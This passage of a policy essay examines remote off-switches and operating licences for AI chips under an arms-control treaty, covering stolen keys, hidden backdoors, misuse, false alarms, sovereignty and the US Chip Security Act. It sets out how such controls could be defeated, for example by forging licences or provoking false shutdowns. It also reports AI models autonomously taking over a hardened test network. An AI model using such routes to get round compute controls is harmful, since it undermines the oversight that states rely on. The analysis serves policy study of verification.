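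Capture means that an outsider, or one party acting alone, gains the use of an override that the parties meant to share or restrict. It can happen through stolen keys, a backdoor (hidden access) added during design or production, misuse by the rightful key holder, or false alarms that trigger a shutdown.

### Stolen keys

The harm a thief could do with a key depends on the type of off-switch. If the chips stop on a signed command, the thief could stop all of them at once. If they run on operating licences, a thief with a copied key could license chips that ought to be off, but the rightful holder could still renew everyone else's licences. The most dangerous key to lose would be one that can change the rules inside the chips, because a thief could loosen the rules for one side and tighten them for the other.

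For arms control, secret unlocking may be worse than a mass shutdown. Everyone would notice a shutdown within hours, and the key holder could start to repair the damage, but a cluster running on forged licences might go unnoticed for months while the other side kept complying with the limit.

People often keep valuable cryptographic keys on machines with no network connection. That would be difficult with the embedded off-switch design, which would need so many licences that its signing keys would be in constant use. Ansari notes that this design stores the matching public keys in memory that cannot be changed after the chip is made. If a private key leaked, the owner could not simply revoke it, and replacing the key might mean replacing the chips.

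If chips needed signatures from several states to run, as under a mutual veto, a thief would have to steal several keys to unlock them. But an attacker who only wanted to stop the chips would just have to prevent one state from signing.

### Backdoors added during design or production

A hidden backdoor could let its creator exempt some chips from the rules or disable others. Because no keys would have been stolen, the key holders would have no reason to change them or suspect a problem.

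Market pressure is one reason Aarne and Petrie doubt commercial security parts. Chip companies compromise on security testing as they rush to release products before their competitors, and their customers are poorly placed to judge the result. Aarne and Petrie find open designs that anyone can examine a promising alternative. Their existing models are OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are security hardware designs, and seL4, an operating system kernel.

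Publishing a design also shows it to attackers. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar concern about publishing the oversight procedures, and their answer applies here. The main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway, so secrecy would mostly hinder independent experts who might find faults.

An open design reduces the risk of a crude backdoor but could still contain a subtle one. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two published US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the device together and justify every choice to one another, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. This should work better for software and chip logic, where engineers can often prove that a design behaves as specified, than for the protective enclosure.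 The science of physical defences is less mature, and Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need a completely new joint design.

A factory might not follow a sound design. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan for supervised production, the factory's machines would make only the approved security processor unless an international representative authorised a change. A different organisation would test every processor, with batches assigned to testing sites at random. Cameras and resident staff from each major bloc would watch the work. Finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and each customer would get a random assortment, so nobody could arrange to buy up a compromised batch.

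To get a backdoor into the chips, a cheating party would have to alter several machines unnoticed, steer the altered batch to a testing site it controlled, and escape the final random checks. Aarne and Petrie judge this extremely difficult and expect that even imperfect supervision would keep production from being the weakest point. That seems reasonable for secret changes made at the factory. But supervision would not protect against a flaw in the approved design, which the factory would copy into every chip.

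Aarne and Petrie also propose paying outside researchers to find flaws and inviting intelligence agencies to try to compromise the production process. The outside researchers would have good reason to report what they find, but an intelligence agency might value a way into its rival's chips far more than any reward, and report only the flaws it did not want to keep for its own use.

Aarne and Petrie's paired security processors, one from each bloc, protect well against a backdoor that approves forbidden work, because the other bloc's processor would not approve it. But they make a wrongful shutdown easier, because either processor can lock the device by giving a different output. If each processor independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, there is a 0.01% chance that both do, which would be necessary to unlock the device for forbidden work. There is about a 2% chance that at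 least one does, which is enough to stop the chip. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, but only if they believed that the blocs would not conspire against them.

### Misuse by the rightful key holder

A government that lawfully holds a key can misuse the override channel without hacking it. During a trade dispute, it could refuse to renew licences and blame a technical fault, or act on a weak suspicion that it would have ignored if it involved a friendly country.

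One protection is to forbid secret controls, as Dalrymple's requirements for flexHEGs do. If the owner and the other parties can see every command, refusal and change of rules, the key holder cannot pass off a sanction as an accident. The ban also makes a hidden backdoor a clear violation of the treaty. It does not protect the keys or stop a government from misusing the override openly.

### False alarms

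An off-switch connected to a monitoring system can stop lawful work even if everyone is honest and all the keys are safe. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a treaty could require disabling chips found away from their registered locations. An error in the location check would then shut down chips that had not moved.

Real breaches would probably be rare, so most alarms could be false even with good instruments. Suppose a monitoring system checks 1,000 clusters a day and wrongly reports a breach once in every 1,000 checks. It would raise about one false alarm a day, so if one real breach occurred in a year, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. If alarms triggered shutdowns, an outsider who learned to provoke them could shut down clusters without holding any key.

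Having an alarm start an inquiry, and letting people decide on the shutdown, would prevent many mistakes but give a real cheat more time. A three-day inquiry would take up nearly half of the week that 1,600 H100s would need to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Nvidia's case against built-in switches

Nvidia, whose chips most of these proposals would have to cover, rejects built-in switches altogether. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement on the subject in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks. Reber previously worked on cybersecurity for the US government.

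In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can bring down the whole system. In his view, a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The damage could spread widely, because Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres. He adds that governments and companies worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors, and that nobody should add flaws on purpose.

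Reber also rejects a comparison with smartphones, which their owners can lock or erase remotely, because these functions are optional software features under the user's control. He likens a hard-wired switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, since some customers might not buy a chip that a foreign government could turn off. The engineering argument is still sound, because any privileged way into a chip is one more thing to defend. But much of the statement concerns switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A treaty could disclose the switch to everyone and require it only in data-centre chips, not in the game consoles and casino machines that Reber also lists.

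The embedded off-switch doesn't depend on a single point because it has thousands of separate checks, but Ansari sees "a single point of failure" in the flexHEG's guarantee processor.

Nvidia objects to outside control of a chip, but it sells attestation itself, so its objection does not extend to evidence that a chip produces with its owner's agreement.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The NSA designed it so that the authorities could still listen when the law allowed. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, each held by a different federal agency. This is known as key escrow.

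According to Nvidia, security researchers found fundamental flaws in the Clipper chip that could let malicious parties tamper with it, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the chip's strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Few private customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

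No one is known to have stolen the escrowed keys, so Clipper is weak evidence for the danger that Nvidia emphasises. It is better evidence that owners will look for ways round a control they dislike, and that expert designers can miss a serious flaw. The encryption method was also secret, which limited outside review. This supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for open designs. Dividing the keys between two agencies did little to reassure critics, because both belonged to the same government. Two rival states holding the keys would be more independent of each other.

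### Salt Typhoon

In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires communications companies to build their systems so that the authorities can intercept a target's communications. Thirty years later, hackers working for another government gained access to some of those systems.

In October 2024, Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-authorised wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in a joint statement quoted by TechTarget. They reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private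 communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

The known extent of the hack had grown by April 2025, when Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) described a two-year campaign against at least nine American companies and reported that the hackers had also reached the companies' systems for legal access requests. There is no public account of how far they got into the most secret surveillance. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that an American official would not say in December 2024 which foreign-intelligence systems they had reached.

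It is also unclear whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, says they did, and that experts had warned about these systems for years. It made this claim while opposing an industry attempt to escape security obligations (EPIC 2025). The joint statement describes what the hackers took but does not say that they entered through the wiretap systems. They may have used ordinary weaknesses, which were plentiful. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher 2026) reports that the US government received a warning in about 2022 that the state of the national networks was "perilous".

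Either way, access that Congress had required for the police gave a foreign intelligence service something valuable to copy. A list of wiretap targets could show China which of its agents the United States was watching. The official accounts quoted above describe spying and do not mention the hackers using the wiretap systems to cut anyone off. The case is therefore direct evidence that a channel for reading information can leak, but only indirect evidence about off-switches. Still, intruders who can hide in a surveillance system for two years might also be able to hide in a licensing system until a crisis.

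The aftermath of the Salt Typhoon hacks suggests that governments may not protect a channel as firmly as they demand it. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, adopted new safeguards in response and then rolled them back. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed a voluntary framework of good practice with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

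### What AI models can break into

AI is making intrusions of this kind much easier. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, a small, weakly defended network.

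Zero Energy is a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division with no instructions on how to do so. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

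Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict what the public can do with these models. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI notes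 that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the models' results.

A treaty body that issues licences would also have an office network, and it could no longer assume that breaking into a well-designed one takes a large team of experts. Competent defenders watching the network might have caught these models, and the test did not involve stealing a key from dedicated security hardware, forging a signature or opening a protected chip. But a lock that could withstand a $1 billion attack would be of little use if an intruder could spend a few hundred dollars to reach the office that signs the licences.

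Other evidence suggests limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes the company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The tests did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outside the laboratory, attackers still rely mostly on familiar mistakes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. It also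 quotes the view of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A licensing body could therefore lose control of its systems because an employee handled a password carelessly, however good its cryptography.

AI can also help defenders. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and reviewers could use the same models to search an open design for flaws before manufacture. The benefit is smaller once the chips are in use, because a company can patch software in days but a flaw in the circuits may remain until the owner replaces the chip. During that time, each new model gives attackers another chance to find the flaw.

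### Channels that only report

The surest way to keep an attacker from using an off-switch is to leave it out of the system. A channel that can only report, such as attestation, can still fail in all the same ways, but the direct damage is smaller.

| Type of capture | Worst direct result with an off-switch | Worst direct result with a read-only channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Lawful chips stop, or forbidden ones run | False reports pass as genuine |
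| Hidden backdoor | Its creator can stop or free chips | Its creator can read secrets or falsify reports |
| Misuse by the rightful holder | A government stops its rival's lawful work | A government uses the reports for spying |
| False alarm | Lawful work stops | An innocent state faces an inquiry |

In every case in the last column, the chips keep running, so a hospital that depends on them is not disrupted. People have time to check a suspicious report against inspections, power readings or the records of a separate network device before they act on it.

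The worst case is smaller only if the channel is read-only. A chip has to accept a challenge before it can answer, and most chips also accept new firmware, so a flaw could let an adversary use a reporting channel to control the chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that is safer in this respect because it sits outside the chips and hands over only hashes.

A read-only channel could also gain some power to stop work, depending on how people respond to it. Nvidia can revoke the certificate that authenticates a chip, and a cautious customer would then refuse to send that chip confidential work. If a treaty counted a revoked certificate as a breach, whoever controlled the certificates could get a state punished without tampering with its chips.

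Leaks may be the more likely problem, as the Salt Typhoon hacks suggest. The verifier's records might reveal where the chips are, how many are working and which sites the inspectors suspect. A hostile government could use them to choose targets, and states refuse inspectors because they fear this. Reporting only hashes or yes-or-no answers would limit what a thief could learn, but a register of locations would be dangerous in any form.

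A state with stolen device keys could send false reports that make a forbidden run look lawful, and an outsider might fabricate evidence of a violation to turn two rivals against each other. If the rivals had threatened to sabotage each other's data centres, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a convincing forgery could lead to an attack. Evidence from a second, unrelated system would make this less likely, because a forger would have to deceive both systems.

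Without the off-switch, however, parties that had confirmed a breach would have to rely on sanctions, on cutting power at known sites, or on force. Only force would stop a hidden cluster whose owner refused to cooperate.

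## Sovereignty and the acceptability of a switch held abroad

Even if engineers could protect an off-switch perfectly against thieves and errors, a government might refuse to let another country hold it. A state that runs its economy or army on chips another state can disable has given up part of its independence, whatever the terms of the treaty, because making misuse of the switch illegal would not restart the chips.

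### Law, dependence and bargaining power

Legal sovereignty is a state's right to govern itself, and agreeing to an off-switch by treaty would not take it away. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions to Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. Two years later the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Germany had broken its treaty obligation to keep the canal open. The judges declined to treat the obligation as a loss of sovereignty, because the right to make binding agreements is part of sovereignty. But the obligation came from the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed in defeat, and this shows that a state can legally consent to a treaty without having had much choice.

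An off-switch held abroad would increase a country's practical dependence on the other side's cooperation. A country that buys foreign chips already needs foreign companies for replacements, repairs and software updates. But if the seller's government bans exports, the chips the country already has keep working, which gives it time to look for other suppliers. With an off-switch, the other side could stop those chips too, perhaps within days.

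A switch held abroad can also weaken a state's bargaining position even if no one uses it. A government that knows its rival could halt its data centres might give way in a dispute over tariffs or territory. The rival would not have broken the treaty or even made an open threat, so inspectors would have nothing to report.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to stay within American export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume selling the H20 to China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

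Lawmakers had indeed made proposals, and members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. But the regulator did not name the experts, and it gave no technical evidence that anyone could track an H20 or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. The public evidence therefore shows only that China suspects a backdoor. Like Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American warhead technology, that suspicion is hard to disprove.

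In the following months Chinese policy turned against American AI chips more broadly. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

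Fear of an American off-switch would explain this policy, but so would a wish to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, and Chinese officials may well have had both.

Sales have since fallen further, partly because of American export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. As China buys fewer American chips, an American override would reach less of China's computing power.

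### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which the Chinese regulator anticipated in its complaint, is meant to show whether exported AI chips have reached a country that the United States bars from having them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Ted Lieu, one of its cosponsors, later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

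Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill in June. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The department could choose from several methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
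- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which a chip answers a trusted server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment's "attestations" are company statements made by people, not signed by the chips. The department could vary the requirements by region and company, and could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

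A chip that failed a location check would keep running, though its owner might have to explain the failure and could face penalties. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

This wording is not a ban. The Act itself would not direct the department to require an off-switch, but the department would keep its other enforcement powers. It would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent the unauthorised use of chips, and could make them compulsory later. A suspicious buyer could reasonably worry that an off-switch might follow, although nothing in the amendment shows that the department plans one.

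The evidence the Act would produce also has gaps. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, examines the committee's March version. She points out that site inspections are optional and that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed.

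Huizenga's June amendment is weaker than the March version in one respect. The March text required a rule making companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, whereas the June text only lets the department include such a rule.

Rehman wants the record of chip locations to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. It could, since most verification schemes start with a register of chips. But the Act exempts chips inside the United States, where a Chinese inspector would most want to look. The American government would also hold the record and decide who could see it.

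### Whether chip tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the requirements in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

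Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The two statements are also partly compatible, because engineers might be able to build a location check that a determined smuggler could still defeat.

Nvidia's recent conduct gives Foster some support. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software. This suggests that tracking is practical when customers cooperate. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, and Nvidia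 would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

The cost to the federal government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost about $12 million by 2031.

Foster's next proposal would go beyond locating chips to controlling them. He intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced AI chips to have a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect. This requirement would be an off-switch, and if it applied to exported chips and the American government issued the licences, the remote shutdown that China alleged in 2025 would become American policy.

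### The defence bill in December 2026

Congressional leaders want to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

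Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to be included in the package, and cites a Bloomberg report that leaders might publish the text within days. As of early December the Act was not law, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's amendment.

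On the day Scott gave his support, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission is a good reason to want to know where chips are, but a weaker reason to want an off-switch, because a government that cannot find smuggled chips would also struggle to show that a switch had stopped them.

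Supporters of the Act do not always distinguish between the two purposes. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March, the chair of the House's select committee on China praised the bill for "implementing location verification and denying our adversaries access to computing power". Location checks could help deny access by exposing smugglers. But a Chinese official reading the statement might see tracking as a first step towards remote control, and the regulator had already linked the two in 2025.

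### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic

The US government has itself objected to a supplier's control over technology its armed forces use. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

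The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument did not require proof that the company had ever interfered with a model in military use. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip also concerned what the company could do, but the chip's backdoor was only alleged, while the American case started from Anthropic's influence over its own models.

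In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A private supplier that wants a say in how the military uses its product is different from a treaty partner acting under agreed rules. Even so, if the Pentagon considers an American company's influence over its AI dangerous, it seems very unlikely to accept chips that need a signature from Beijing.

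### Allied fears about the F-35

Allies worry about remote disabling too. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended military aid. Some Europeans then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35, an American fighter flown by many allied air forces. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that a "kill switch" in the aircraft was more than a rumour. Rasmus Jarlov, the chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 and could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Danish weapons if Denmark refused.

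No public evidence emerged that the F-35 had such a switch. The American office that manages the programme denied that one existed, and Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the aircraft was not remote-controlled.

The allies' practical dependence is much better established. They rely on the United States for software updates, many spare parts and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise threats. If Washington withdrew this support, the aircraft could still take off, but they would become harder to maintain and less effective over time. Denmark evidently found the risk tolerable, since it decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more F-35s. But it was buying from an ally it had worked with for decades, and the aircraft had few equals.

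Ukraine's armed forces already use Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for government users. President Zelenskyy contends that curbs on the network are hampering Ukraine's defences against drones. SpaceX denies throttling it, according to Newsroom America. By contrast, nobody disputes that Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else.

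### Reciprocity and unequal chip production

Supporters of a shared off-switch can argue that it would be reciprocal, like a mutual veto, but equal legal powers can still threaten one side much more than the other.

Suppose that in a shutdown one country would lose 80% of its AI computing for the three years it needed to build replacements, while the other would lose 20% for six months. The first would lose the equivalent of 2.4 years of its total AI computing and the second 0.1 years, so the same power to refuse a licence would threaten the first country with a proportional loss 24 times as large. These figures are invented, but the United States and its allies do dominate the design of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

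China also depends on chips outside its territory. Chinese AI companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, a practice that new American rules restrict. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The United States can therefore already slow a leading Chinese developer without an off-switch.

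The MATCH Act's servicing rule would give the United States another form of this control. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and a factory might have to reduce output if the manufacturer's engineers could not come. This would take longer to have an effect than refusing an operating licence, and the factory might find other engineers, but the owner would still need a foreign government's permission to maintain equipment it had paid for.

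A reciprocal switch would also have to cover chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act exempts them, which makes sense for an anti-smuggling law but would be unacceptable in a treaty between equals.

### Consent and the right to leave

A second answer is that the state would have agreed to the switch, unlike a buyer who discovers a hidden one. Open consent removes much of the fear of secret controls and, as the *Wimbledon* judgment suggests, answers the legal objection. It does less to address dependence, because a state may agree when it has few alternatives and later find it too hard to leave.

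Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice. A similar right would mean little for a state whose chips stopped working a few days after it announced its withdrawal.

Negotiators could make the switch easier to accept by guaranteeing licences throughout the three-month notice period. This would give a state that left in good faith time to arrange other computing, but it would also weaken the switch, because a state that left in order to race ahead would keep its licences for the same three months.

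### Shared keys and civilian-only limits

If several states shared the keys and all had to sign each licence, any one of them could still block it, and most countries would have no key. If the United States and China held one key each, India, Brazil and Germany would have to run their data centres on licences that two other countries controlled. Adding key holders would give more states a say but slow agreement, and some countries would still be left out. A country without a key might prefer a system that only collects evidence, because it could reveal what the country's data centres were doing but could not shut them down.

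Limiting the switch to civilian chips would address the most serious military fear, that a rival could disable an army on the first day of a war. But the same chips can serve a bank or a general staff, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was using the exempt military chips for a forbidden training run. Those chips would be at the sites that armed forces guard most closely. If the exemption were large enough, a state could run the whole forbidden project on exempt chips.

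An army may also depend on civilian computing. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the military used a commercial company's models, and the data centres behind such services could fall under a switch that covers only civilian systems. Exempting every service an army uses would make the exemption much larger.

Aarne and Petrie suggest applying a veto only to the development of new models. This seems more promising, but the weaker side would still have to accept a foreign veto over its progress in a technology that both governments consider decisive.

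### China's growing domestic supply

China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI chips. In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule for new generations of its Ascend AI chips up to 2028, and a government order to state-funded data centres gives Chinese chips a protected market. China earlier built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, partly to avoid relying on the American GPS.

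More equal chip production would make reciprocity fairer, but it would also take away Washington's ability to impose a switch through exports. Washington can require features in the chips American companies sell, but not in chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Beijing would have to order the switch itself and let foreign inspectors confirm that it worked.

China therefore has the most reason to distrust an American proposal when the United States has the most leverage. Trying to use that leverage could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Events since July 2025 are consistent with this, although American export bans have given China the same incentive.

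### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Before President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was greater transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

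The two governments described the summit's result differently. According to the Chinese account quoted by Lonergan, the countries could continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it "under human control". The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The agreement contained no means of verification or enforcement, and therefore no override channel that either country could use on the other's chips or models. Officials may have raised the idea privately, but there is no public sign that they did.

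Experts in a long-running US-Chinese dialogue had published more detailed proposals earlier that month. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted red lines to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the term for different levels of autonomy.

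Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental or unauthorised. The hotline would help only if the other government answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks officials in Beijing will not talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

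Under these recommendations, each government would keep control of its own AI and promise to use it within limits, and neither would have a switch over the other's systems. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, although the incident channel agreed at the summit resembles Jiang's hotline.

China's broader position is hard to reconcile with a foreign switch. China handles AI through the arms control department of its foreign ministry, so it has officials whose job is to negotiate such limits. But it also argues, as AsiaOne notes, that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. China could easily describe an American off-switch in the chips it buys as one of those barriers.
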